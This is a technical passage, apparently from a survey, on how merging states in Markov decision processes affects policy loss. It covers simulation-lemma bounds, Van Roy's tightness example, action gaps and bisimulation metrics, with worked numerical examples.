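Abel and colleagues also considered two criteria that compare an action's share of the total instead of its value. The simpler one, which they call multinomial, uses the share $Q^*(s,a)/N(s)$, where $N(s)$ is the sum of the optimal Q-values of all the actions in $s$. Two states may merge if their shares differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action and their totals differ by at most $k\varepsilon$, for some constant $k$. A Q-value is its share times the total. The total is at most $|A|/(1-\gamma)$ and a share is at most 1, so

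$$|Q^*(s_1,a)-Q^*(s_2,a)|\;\le\;\varepsilon\Big(\frac{|A|}{1-\gamma}+k\Big).$$

The states therefore satisfy the optimal-Q criterion with this larger tolerance, which can go straight into the earlier bound.

Comparing shares can group two states whose Q-values have the same ratios between actions but different magnitudes. However, the condition on the totals removes most of this benefit. For example, a state with Q-values 10 and 5 has the same shares as one with 5 and 2.5, but their totals differ by 7.5, so at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the constant $k$ must be 750. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on the loss is then 1,540, although the loss can be at most 10.

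The other criterion uses the Boltzmann share, $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all actions. Abel and colleagues give a similar bound for it, but their proof replaces $e^x$ with $1+x$, which is accurate only for $x$ near 0. Suppose one state has Q-values 10 and 0, and another has about 9.9999 and 1, with the 9.9999 chosen so that the two sums are equal. The Boltzmann shares differ by less than 0.0001, and because the sums are equal, $k$ can be 0. The formula in the proof then gives a limit of 0.0016 on the difference between Q-values, but the second action's values differ by 1. Ishibashi and colleagues' bound for the same criterion in games has a factor of $e^{2/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about 485 million at $\gamma=0.9$.

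### The simulation lemma

States can be merged without knowing $Q^*$ by comparing their rewards and transitions. The basic tool is the simulation lemma, which bounds the value error of a slightly inaccurate model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration.

Take two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor, and run the same policy $\pi$ in both. Write $R^\pi(s)$ for the expected reward in $s$ and $P^\pi(s'\mid s)$ for the chance of moving to $s'$, with hats for the second MDP. Suppose that in every state

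$$|R^\pi(s)-\hat R^\pi(s)|\le\varepsilon_R\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'}|P^\pi(s'\mid s)-\hat P^\pi(s'\mid s)|\le\varepsilon_T.$$

The sum runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common, so half of it is the share of probability that the second model puts in the wrong place. The lemma states that in every state

$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

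To prove it, write each value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and let $\Delta$ be the largest value error over all states. The difference between the two values splits into three parts:

$$V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)=\big[R^\pi(s)-\hat R^\pi(s)\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P^\pi(s'\mid s)-\hat P^\pi(s'\mid s)\big]V^\pi(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P^\pi(s'\mid s)\big[V^\pi(s')-\hat V^\pi(s')\big].$$

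The reward part is at most $\varepsilon_R$. The last part is at most $\gamma\Delta$, because it averages value errors that are themselves at most $\Delta$. For the middle part, subtract the constant $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from every $V^\pi(s')$. This leaves the sum unchanged, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after the subtraction none is further than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from zero, and the middle part is at most $\gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. Hence

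$$\Delta\;\le\;\varepsilon_R+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma\Delta,$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

Errors in the reward add up over time, which accounts for one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. An error in the transitions has a larger effect because it can send the agent to a state from which the total future reward is lower, and it can also recur at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward error of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound, while misplacing 1% of the transition probability at each step ($\varepsilon_T=0.02$) adds 0.9.

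The lemma compares one policy in two models, whereas suboptimality compares two policies in one model. Lobel and Parr connect them with a short argument. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in the approximate model and $\pi^*$ the best in the true one. Then

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

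The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ in the approximate model. The lemma bounds the other two. An agent that plans in the approximate model therefore loses at most twice the value error, which is 2 out of a possible 10 with the numbers above.

### Applying the lemma to merged states

The lemma does not apply directly to an abstract problem, because it has fewer states than the ground problem. But the same proof works if we compare the chances of reaching each group instead of each state, because all members of a group have the same value in the abstract problem. This covers any policy that acts alike in merged states. The best ground policy may act differently in them, so for that policy we compare the largest action value in each problem, as in the first step of the optimal-Q proof. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses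 the argument twice, once for the optimal values and once for the value of any policy that depends only on the merged state.

Ravindran and Barto had obtained a bound of this type in 2004 from earlier results by Whitt on dynamic programming. They measure how far the ground problem departs from the averaged model:

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(K_r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_r\,\frac{K_p}{2}\Big).$$

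$K_r$ is the largest difference between a ground reward and the averaged reward that replaces it. $K_p$ is the same for transitions, with the differences summed over all groups, and $\delta_r$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards in the abstract problem. If all abstract rewards are equal, errors in the transitions cause no loss. The bound also covers abstractions that rename actions, and its value depends on the weights used to compute the averages. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) applies the bound to agents whose feedback arrives several steps late.

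In the two-state example, the averaged reward is 0.975 and the ground rewards are 1 and 0.95, so $K_r=0.025$. Both actions keep the agent in the only group, so $K_p=0$. The bound is $2\times0.025/0.1=0.5$, which equals the lifted policy's loss from $x_2$.

### How the number of states enters the bound

Ravindran and Barto's quantities describe a particular abstraction after someone has built it. The model criterion of Abel and colleagues sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, for rewards and for the chance of reaching each group. Because the tolerance applies to each group separately, the bound grows with the number of states:

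$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Abel and colleagues derive it in two moves. They first argue that merged states have optimal Q-values within

$$B=\frac{\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

of each other, and then put $B$ in place of the tolerance in the optimal-Q bound. This produces the third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the two-state example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $|S|=2$, the result is 190, or 19 times the largest loss possible.

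Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, reported an issue in this proof and gave what they believed to be the first complete one. The derivation of the limit $B$ on the Q-values fails because it treats all states in a group as equally valuable when it adds up the differences in transitions, but merged states can have different values.

An example with three states and one action shows the failure. One state, the good state, gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other two give no reward, and the abstraction merges them. The agent has a 0.1% chance per step of moving from one of them to the good state, and it never leaves the other. The two states' probabilities of moving to each group differ by 0.001, so the pair satisfies the criterion with $\varepsilon=0.001$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $B$ is 0.028, but the values of the two states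 are 0.089 and 0, so they differ by more than three times $B$.

Ali Taïga and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the abstract Q-values with the true ones directly, as in the simulation lemma. Let $D$ be the largest difference between them and $|\bar S|$ the number of abstract states. Each of the $|\bar S|$ groups contributes a transition error of at most $\varepsilon$, which can affect a future worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

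$$D\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,|\bar S|}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|\bar S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The same limit holds for the gap between the abstract value and what the lifted policy earns, and adding the two gives

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|\bar S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

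This bound has one fewer factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ than the 2016 bound and depends on the number of abstract states instead of ground states. It is never larger than the 2016 bound, so the 2016 bound is true even though its proof has a faulty step. Repairing that step and keeping the rest of the proof would have given a fourth factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The 2018 bound can be useful where the 2016 bound is vacuous. In the grid of three columns and a hundred rows where one rewarding cell gives a reward of 0.999 instead of 1, a tolerance of 0.001 reduces the 300 states to 3. With $\gamma=0.9$, the maximum return is 10. The 2016 bound is 540, and the 2018 bound is 0.56, or 5.6% of the maximum. The lifted policy actually loses at most 0.009, when it keeps the agent in the cell with reward 0.999.

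On the two-state example, the 2018 bound is 10 and still vacuous. Its formula includes a transition error for every abstract state, although this example has only one and the agent always stays in it. Without that term the bound would be 1. The remaining factor of 2 comes from using the 0.05 difference between the two ground rewards instead of the 0.025 difference between each reward and their average.

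| Bound on the loss in the two-state example | Value |
|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues, similar optimal Q-values | 10 |
| Abel and colleagues, similar models | 190 |
| Ali Taïga and colleagues, similar models | 10 |
| Ravindran and Barto, averaged model | 0.5 |
| Actual loss from $x_2$ | 0.5 |

Small differences in transitions, like small differences in rewards, can lead a planner to choose a bad action. Ali Taïga and colleagues construct an MDP with three states, two of which, $s_0$ and $s_1$, satisfy the model criterion and are merged. In $s_0$, the first action never earns any reward, and the second is worth $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The first action has a small chance of reaching the high-reward third state from $s_1$ but none from $s_0$, so averaging gives the merged state half that chance. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first action appears to be worth 2.04 in the merged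 state and the second 0.25. The planner therefore picks the first, and an agent that starts in $s_0$ earns 0 instead of 0.5.

The bound was meant for a study of exploration. An agent that explores the abstract problem may only reach a policy within a fixed distance of optimal, but the limit on its number of poor steps grows with the square of the number of abstract states rather than ground states.

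### What happened when the tolerance grew

Abel and colleagues tested merging states by their optimal Q-values in five small problems, with $\gamma=0.95$. They solved each problem completely, then built the groups greedily and weighted all states in a group equally. They ran 200 trials per setting in Taxi and the random MDPs and 20 in the other three problems. For each $\varepsilon$, they recorded the number of abstract states and the value of the lifted policy from the initial state.

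| Problem | Ground states | Where the reward comes from | As $\varepsilon$ grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| NChain | 10 | 1 for reaching the end of a chain, 0.2 for going back to the start | Fewer states, no loss of value |
| Upworld | 40 | Moves that end in the top row | 10 states already at $\varepsilon=0$, with no loss |
| Minefield | 40 | 1 for moving up in the top row, 0 for stepping on one of five mines, 0.2 otherwise | Fewer states, almost no loss |
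| Taxi | 626 | Delivering the passenger | Stable up to 0.02, then a sudden fall |
| Random MDP | 100 | Spread over the states | States and value both fell smoothly |

In NChain the agent's actions have the opposite effect 20% of the time, and in Minefield its moves go wrong 1% of the time, so the results do not depend on a perfectly predictable environment.

In Taxi, the number of states and the value barely changed up to a tolerance of about 0.02. Between 0.02 and 0.025, the number of states fell without lowering the value, but beyond that the value fell steeply. Abel and colleagues attribute this steep fall to the reward, which the agent earns only by completing the task. Once the abstraction discards a fact needed to complete it, the agent earns nothing.

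A rough calculation suggests why this happens near 0.02. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1 and the agent is 15 steps away from it, so its state has a value of $0.95^{14}\approx0.49$. Bumping into a wall wastes one step and reduces that value by 5%, or 0.024. Now take two states at this distance. In the first, the agent should go up and a wall blocks the way right. In the second, the agent should go right and a wall blocks the way up. The Q-values of the two states differ by only 0.024 for each of these actions, so a slightly larger tolerance lets the abstraction merge them. If the abstract policy then goes up, the agent in the second state bumps into the wall forever, and these small losses add up to the full 0.49.

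Random MDPs have no such trap, because a poor choice only moves the agent to other states where it can still collect rewards. Abel and colleagues attribute the smooth decline to the large number of near-optimal policies, many of which remain available when the abstraction discards the information needed for the best one.

With $\gamma=0.95$, the optimal-Q bound is $800\,\varepsilon$, and the largest possible loss in any MDP is 20. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, where Taxi still kept its full value, the bound is 16. This is vacuous for Taxi if a delivery gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, because the agent then cannot lose more than 1. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the tolerance Abel and colleagues used for Minefield and to illustrate the random MDPs, the bound is 400.

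The experiments show how much these problems can shrink, but not how an agent could find the groups without first solving the problem. Abel and colleagues argue that approximate criteria need only knowledge an agent can gather before it has a full solution. That is most plausible for the model criterion, which they did not test, reasoning that it reduces to the optimal-Q criterion with a different tolerance. They also measured the value from only one initial state, whereas the bounds cover the worst state. In the two-state example, such a test would find no loss if the agent started in $x_1$ and a loss of 0.5 if it started in $x_2$.

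## How close the bounds come to the real loss

When $\gamma=0.9$, the optimal-Q bound is 200 times the tolerance. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) constructs a problem in which a policy closely related to the lifted policy loses that much, so for that policy the large constant is not just the result of a loose proof.

### A problem that attains the bound

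Van Roy's agent stores one value $\hat v$ per abstract state, but it chooses its action by looking one step ahead from the ground state it is in. It takes the action with the largest

$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat v(\phi(s')).$$

Each group's stored value is the weighted average of this maximum over the group's members. Unlike the lifted policy, the agent can act differently in merged states, but to do so it has to know the rewards and transitions of its current state. In the two-state example, this knowledge removes the loss. Both states have an optimal value of 10, so $\hat v=10$, and in $x_2$ the agent compares $0.95+9$ with $1+9$ and correctly takes $b$.

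Let $e$ be the best achievable approximation error, meaning the smallest error with which any function that is constant on each group can match $V^*$ in every state. This is half the largest difference in $V^*$ between merged states. Van Roy shows that for any fixed weights that give every group some weight, and in every state,

$$(1-\gamma)\big[V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big]\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e.$$

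The factor $1-\gamma$ on the left turns a discounted total into an average loss per step. Dividing both sides by it gives a limit of $4\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$ on the total loss, or $360\,e$ when $\gamma=0.9$. This is 180 times the difference between merged states, close to the factor of 200 in the optimal-Q bound.

Van Roy's matching example uses costs, but the version below uses rewards, with $\gamma=0.9$. It has 200 states in two groups of 100, "left" and "right", and each group has one special state called its hub.

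| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hub | either | 0.5 | Left hub |
| 99 other left states | either | 0.48 | Left hub |
| Right hub | return | 0.5 | Left hub |
| Right hub | stay | 0.2 | Right hub |
| 99 other right states | either | 0.52 | Right hub |

The right hub is the only state with a real choice, and returning is clearly better. Under the optimal policy, both hubs are worth 5, the other left states 4.98 and the other right states 5.02. Merged states differ in value by only 0.02, so $e=0.01$.

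With equal weights, the left group has an average reward of 0.4802 and always leads back to itself, so its stored value is 4.802. The right group's stored value is 5.168. At the right hub, returning therefore appears to be worth $0.5+0.9\times4.802=4.82$ and staying $0.2+0.9\times5.168=4.85$. The agent stays forever and collects 0.2 per step, for a discounted return of 2 instead of 5. The loss is 3, and the bound is 3.6.

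An ordinary left state earns 0.02 less than the hub, but only once, because the next state is the hub. The merged problem has no hub, only a typical left state that earns 0.48 at every step, so the 0.02 difference becomes permanent and adds up to about 0.2. The same happens on the right, with the opposite sign. If the groups are larger and the penalty for staying is closer to 0.36, the loss approaches 3.6. Van Roy also adds a small chance of restarting in a random state, so that the agent can get from any state to any other.

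The value of $e$ does not grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, all optimal values in the example are close to 50, but those of merged states still differ by 0.02. With large groups, the agent would stay for any penalty below 3.96, and its total loss would approach 396, which is again the bound. Such a loss is impossible with rewards between 0 and 1, which limit the penalty in the table to 0.5. At that penalty, the agent earns nothing at the right hub and loses the full 50.

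The lifted policy makes the same mistake here. The two actions differ only at the right hub, so averaging over the group does not change which one ranks higher. This case doesn't test the optimal-Q bound, though, because the bound is vacuous. Staying is worth 4.7 at the hub and 5.02 elsewhere in the group, so the tolerance has to be 0.32.

For a fair test, we can add an unmerged crossroads where one action earns 0.5 and leads to the left hub, and the other earns 0.2 and leads to the right hub. Each hub now earns 0.5 and leads back to the crossroads, whatever the action. Merged states now differ by 0.02 in their optimal Q-values, so the bound is 4. The planner overrates the right group by enough to take the action that earns 0.2 at every visit to the crossroads, which is every second step, and loses $0.3/(1-0.81)=1.58$. With larger groups and a larger gap between the two rewards at the crossroads,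 the loss approaches 1.89. For general $\gamma$, this construction comes within a factor of $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ of the optimal-Q bound, or about 2 when $\gamma$ is near 1. The loss can therefore grow with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no proof can remove the square from the bound for an arbitrary choice of weights.

### Weighting states by how often the agent visits them

In the example, the planner gives equal weight to 99 states that the agent hardly ever visits and one in which it spends its life. Van Roy's remedy is to weight each state by how often the resulting policy visits it in the long run. If the stored values solve their equation with these weights, and the policy visits every group, then

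$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d(s)\big[V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\big]\;\le\;2\gamma\,e,$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$. The limit is smaller by a factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 200 when $\gamma=0.99$. It concerns an average over visited states, whereas the first bound covers the worst state. Van Roy shows that the two left-hand sides become equal as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the starting state then matters less and less.

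The proof depends on the long-run shares $d$ staying the same from one step to the next. The average stored value, $m$, is therefore the same for the current state and the next one. Each stored value averages the reward plus the discounted stored value of the next state, so $m=\bar r+\gamma m$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward per step. This gives $m=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which is exactly what the policy obtains on average. The agent's predictions can still be wrong for individual states, but their average is correct. (In the example with equal weights, it predicted 5.168 for the right group and obtained 2 from the hub.) The remaining error comes from comparing $V^*$ with stored values that are within $2e/(1-\gamma)$ of it, and this error enters once instead of at every step.

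In the example, if restarts are rare and the left hub occasionally sends the agent to the right hub, nearly all visits to each group are visits to its hub. Both groups then have a stored value of about 5. Returning appears to be worth 5 and staying appears to be worth 4.7, so the agent returns.

The weights and the policy depend on each other, and Van Roy points out that the equation may have no solution. If the agent randomises its choices slightly, a solution always exists and the bound gains a small extra term, but no known algorithm was guaranteed to find that solution. In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy argues that temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each stored value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, reaches such a solution if it converges. The paper does not establish whether it converges.

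For tasks that restart after $H$ steps, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, later gave an algorithm that merges state-action pairs whose optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The algorithm starts its estimates at the highest possible value, adds a bonus for rarely visited groups, and updates only from the trajectory it has just collected. Its average loss per step is guaranteed to fall eventually to at most $6\varepsilon$, whatever the length of the task. Dong and colleagues contrast this with several common methods whose worst-case loss per step is of order $\varepsilon H$. One of these methods samples past trajectories uniformly from a replay buffer, much as most deep reinforcement learning agents do. Old trajectories come from old policies, so the mix of states in the buffer no longer matches the mix that the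 current policy visits.

No algorithm can remove the loss entirely. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* constructs a four-state MDP in which two merged states need different actions to reach the goal. The agent is equally likely to be in either one, and its history gives no clue which, so memory doesn't help as it would in the two-state example. The agent picks the right action half the time and reaches the goal at half the best possible rate, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The total loss of a learner that sees all four states grows only with the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors.

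### The tightest simulation lemma

Lobel and Parr show that the classical simulation lemma's bound on the value error is far too large when the transition error $\varepsilon_T$ is not small compared with $1-\gamma$. The classical proof adds the full transition error at every step, even though probability that is already misplaced cannot be misplaced again. Suppose the model misplaces 10% of the probability per step, so $\varepsilon_T=0.2$. After ten steps, the classical total is 100%, and it keeps growing with each further step. The true figure after ten steps is at most $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$.

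Lobel and Parr track the overlap, which is the amount of probability that the two models place on the same states. It starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_T/2$ of it, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$. On the overlap, the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. On the rest, they can differ by 1, the whole range of rewards. Adding up the discounted differences gives

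$$|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big[1-(1-\varepsilon_R)\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon_T}{2}\Big)^t\Big]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

With exact rewards and $\gamma=0.9$, the two limits compare as follows. No value error can exceed 10.

| Probability misplaced per step | Classical limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.83 |
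| 10% | 9 | 4.74 |
| 50% | 45 | 8.18 |
| 100% | 90 | 9 |

The new bound is tight, as an example with two states shows. Each state leads back to itself, and the first earns a reward of 1 per step while the second earns 0. The inaccurate model gives the first state a reward of $1-\varepsilon_R$ and a probability of $\varepsilon_T/2$ per step of moving to the second. With exact rewards, a 10% chance of moving and a discount factor of 0.9, the model predicts a value of 5.26 for the first state, where the true value is 10, an error of 4.74. Because the agent never leaves the second state and earns nothing there, the chance of moving has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81.

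For small errors the classical lemma is almost exact, and Lobel and Parr prove that no bound linear in the two errors can be smaller. Their own bound improves on it most when $\gamma$ is high. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1% of the transition probability misplaced per step, the classical bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and theirs is 49.7.

The result carries over to merged states. The averaged transitions between groups can be turned into a model over all the ground states by spreading the probability of landing in each group over its members, in the proportions that the ground problem has for that state and action. This model's error equals the error between groups, and its optimal policy is the lifted policy. The suboptimality is then at most twice the value error. The doubling reduces the benefit, because with 10% of the probability misplaced, the limit on the loss is 9.5 out of 10. Lobel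 and Parr prove that their limit is tight for the value error, not for the loss of a policy. In the two-state example, the transitions are exact after merging, so the old and new lemmas both limit the loss to 0.5, which is the actual loss from $x_2$.

Lobel and Parr also improve a bound for agents that choose among multi-step routines, each of which runs until the agent leaves its current abstract state. The earlier bound grows without limit as the number of states increases. It is 30 with 300 states, $\gamma=0.9$, exact rewards and an error of 0.001 in the discounted chance of ending in each state. The new bound is 7.5 for the same case and can never exceed 10.

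### The action gap

All these limits depend on how wrong the predictions can be. The loss also depends on how much worse the wrong action is, and the action gap measures this. For a single action it is

$$\mathrm{gap}(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a),$$

the cost of taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The gap of a state is the smallest gap among its suboptimal actions. The suboptimality of any policy is the discounted sum of the gaps it incurs:

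$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathrm{gap}(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

In the two-state example, the wrong action has a gap of 0.05 in both states, so no policy can lose more than $0.05/(1-0.9)=0.5$. The lifted policy loses exactly this much when it starts in $x_2$.

A small gap also makes the mistake possible. If every predicted action value is within $\Lambda$ of its true value, the best action can look worse than another only if their true values differ by at most $2\Lambda$. *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* (2026) uses this condition to limit the effect of network errors on the chosen action. In the two-state example, errors of up to 0.25 in the abstract values could reverse a gap of up to 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.05.

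Suppose we change the rewards so that $a$ gives 1 in $x_1$ and 0.995 in $x_2$, and $b$ gives 0.8 in both. The optimal Q-values of the two states still differ by at most 0.05, so the optimal-Q bound is still 10. But the abstract values are off by at most 0.025, while the gaps between the two actions' values are about 0.2. The planner therefore chooses $a$, which is optimal in both states, so the loss is zero.

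Thus, as *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains, a larger gap makes confusing the two actions more harmful but less likely. In Van Roy's example, staying has a gap of 0.3, which is the worst size because the errors in the stored values are just large enough to reverse it. If staying earned 0.15 instead of 0.2, the gap would be 0.35, the agent would return, and the loss would drop from 3 to zero.

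An agent's loss in practice therefore depends on how many of the states it visits have small gaps. The 2014 paper assumes that the probability of a gap between 0 and $x$ is at most of order $x^\zeta$, so a larger $\zeta$ means fewer small gaps. A mistake loses at most $2\Lambda$ and can happen only where the gap is at most $2\Lambda$, so the average loss per step is at most of order $\Lambda^{1+\zeta}$, provided the assumption holds for the states the policy visits. With $\zeta=1$, halving the prediction error divides the limit on the loss by four, compared with two without the assumption.

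Gaps also affect learning from data. In *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2019), each suboptimal action adds a term to the bound on the loss during learning, and that term shrinks as the action's gap grows. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changed the learning rule to widen the gaps while keeping optimal actions optimal. This significantly improved performance in experiments, which suggests that small gaps were reducing those agents' reward.

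### Lifting the policy with more care

The lifted policy copies one action to every member of a group, but an agent that can still observe the ground state can choose actions in other ways. For example, Van Roy's one-step lookahead removes the loss in the two-state example without changing the groups. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compares a naive and a smart strategy for lifting an abstract policy, a step it calls refinement. It uses a form of bisimulation that is weaker than the same-model criterion ("model irrelevance") and so permits coarser groups. It proves loss bounds for both strategies when the bisimulation is only approximate, and the bound for the smart strategy is strictly better.

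The workshop paper also tested both strategies on Garnet MDPs, which *MICo* (2021) describes as randomly generated problems with a chosen number of states and actions. The smart strategy performed significantly better, which the paper attributes to the action gap. The two-state example shows how a small gap can make the lifting step matter. Copying the abstract action loses 0.05 at every step, because the merged values are too coarse to distinguish actions with a gap that small. Looking one step ahead does distinguish them, because the agent compares the true rewards of its current state, and the stored future value cancels since it is the same for both actions.

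To choose an action by lookahead, an agent needs a model of the ground problem, or at least accurate estimates of the next reward and next state. It may not have such estimates if it merged states because it had too little data to tell them apart.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The worst-case bounds hold for every MDP, and the matching examples show that some MDPs come close to them. But those examples need four conditions to hold at once. The weights must favour states that the agent rarely visits, the errors in the two groups must have opposite signs, the gap must be just small enough to reverse, and the mistake must lead the agent back to where it can repeat it.

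*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compared bounds with true losses in 100 random Garnet MDPs, each with 20 states and five actions. In one test, which carried a policy from one MDP to another, an earlier measure of the distance between the two problems failed to bound the true loss, while the new bound held consistently. Tests on random problems can expose a measure that is not a valid bound, but they are unlikely to produce a problem as harmful as Van Roy's. In these MDPs each action can lead to half of the states, so a wrong choice usually sends the agent to a different state, where it may well choose correctly.

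Mistakes can do more harm in many real tasks than in random ones. In Taxi, driving into a wall has an action gap of only 0.024 by the rough calculation in the previous section, but the taxi stays where it is and can repeat the mistake forever.

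## Bisimulation metrics: measuring how differently two states behave

A tolerance only says whether an abstraction may merge two states. A distance says how different they are, and it can take account of how similar their next states are, which a tolerance on each group's probability ignores. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, turned exact bisimulation into a distance of this kind. Two states are close if every action gives similar rewards in both and leads to next states that are themselves close:

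$$d(s,t)=\max_{a}\Big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big).$$

The distance is zero exactly when the two states are bisimilar. It is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$, because rewards can differ by at most 1 at each step. Ferns and colleagues weight the reward and future terms so that distances never exceed 1, typically by $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ respectively. With these weights, dividing their distances by $1-\gamma$ gives the form above.

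### Finding the distance by repeated updates

Since $d$ appears on both sides, the equation doesn't give the distance directly. We can find it by starting with a distance of zero between all states, putting that into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. This always converges to the same answer from any starting point, because each update brings any two candidate distances closer together.

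To see why, let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between two candidates $d$ and $d'$ over all pairs of states. Take the plan for turning one distribution into another that moves mass the smallest average distance under $d'$. The plan moves a total mass of 1, so its average distance is at most $\Delta$ larger under $d$, and the best plan under $d$ has an average distance no larger than that. The same holds with $d$ and $d'$ swapped, so the two Wasserstein distances differ by at most $\Delta$, and after one update the candidates differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$. An update leaves solutions of the equation unchanged, so any two solutions satisfy $\Delta\le\gamma\Delta$, which forces $\Delta=0$. The 2004 paper used a different proof, which established a smallest solution. *MICo* credits the contraction argument to a 2011 paper in which Ferns and colleagues extended the distance to continuous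 state spaces.

If every distance starts at zero, the error after $n$ updates is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 updates bring every distance to within 0.01 of its final value.

In the two-state example, no action moves the agent, so the Wasserstein distance between the next states is just the current distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The rewards differ by $\delta=0.05$ for both actions, so each update computes $0.05+0.9\,d(x_1,x_2)$:

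| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d(x_1,x_2)$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.1355 | 0.326 | 0.497 | 0.5 |

The limit solves $d=\delta+\gamma d$, so it is $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. This equals the lifted policy's loss from $x_2$, because both are discounted sums of the same per-step difference of 0.05.

When actions move the agent, the distance also depends on where they lead. In the three-state counterexample to the proof of Abel and colleagues, one poor state has a 0.1% chance per step of reaching the good state and the other has none. The good state is at distance 10 from the second poor state. The distance between the two poor states, $d$, satisfies $d=0.9\,(0.001\times10+0.999\,d)$, so it is about 0.089, which equals the difference between their values.

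The distance also stays small within each column of the three-column grid after the single reward change that prevented exact merging. Two cells in the same column differ in reward by at most 0.001, and any action takes both to a common column. The distance between them is therefore at most $0.001/(1-0.9)=0.01$ on a scale of 0 to 10.

### What a small distance guarantees

The optimal values of two states differ by no more than the distance between them. The proof of Ferns and colleagues follows value iteration, a standard method that computes $V_n(s)$, the most an agent can earn in $n$ steps from $s$, for larger and larger $n$. Let $d_n$ be the distance after $n$ updates. At the start, $V_0$ and $d_0$ are both zero, so the claim holds. If it holds after $n$ steps, then

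$$|V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)|\le\max_a\Big(|R(s,a)-R(t,a)|+\gamma\Big|\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid t,a)\big]V_n(s')\Big|\Big)\le d_{n+1}(s,t).$$

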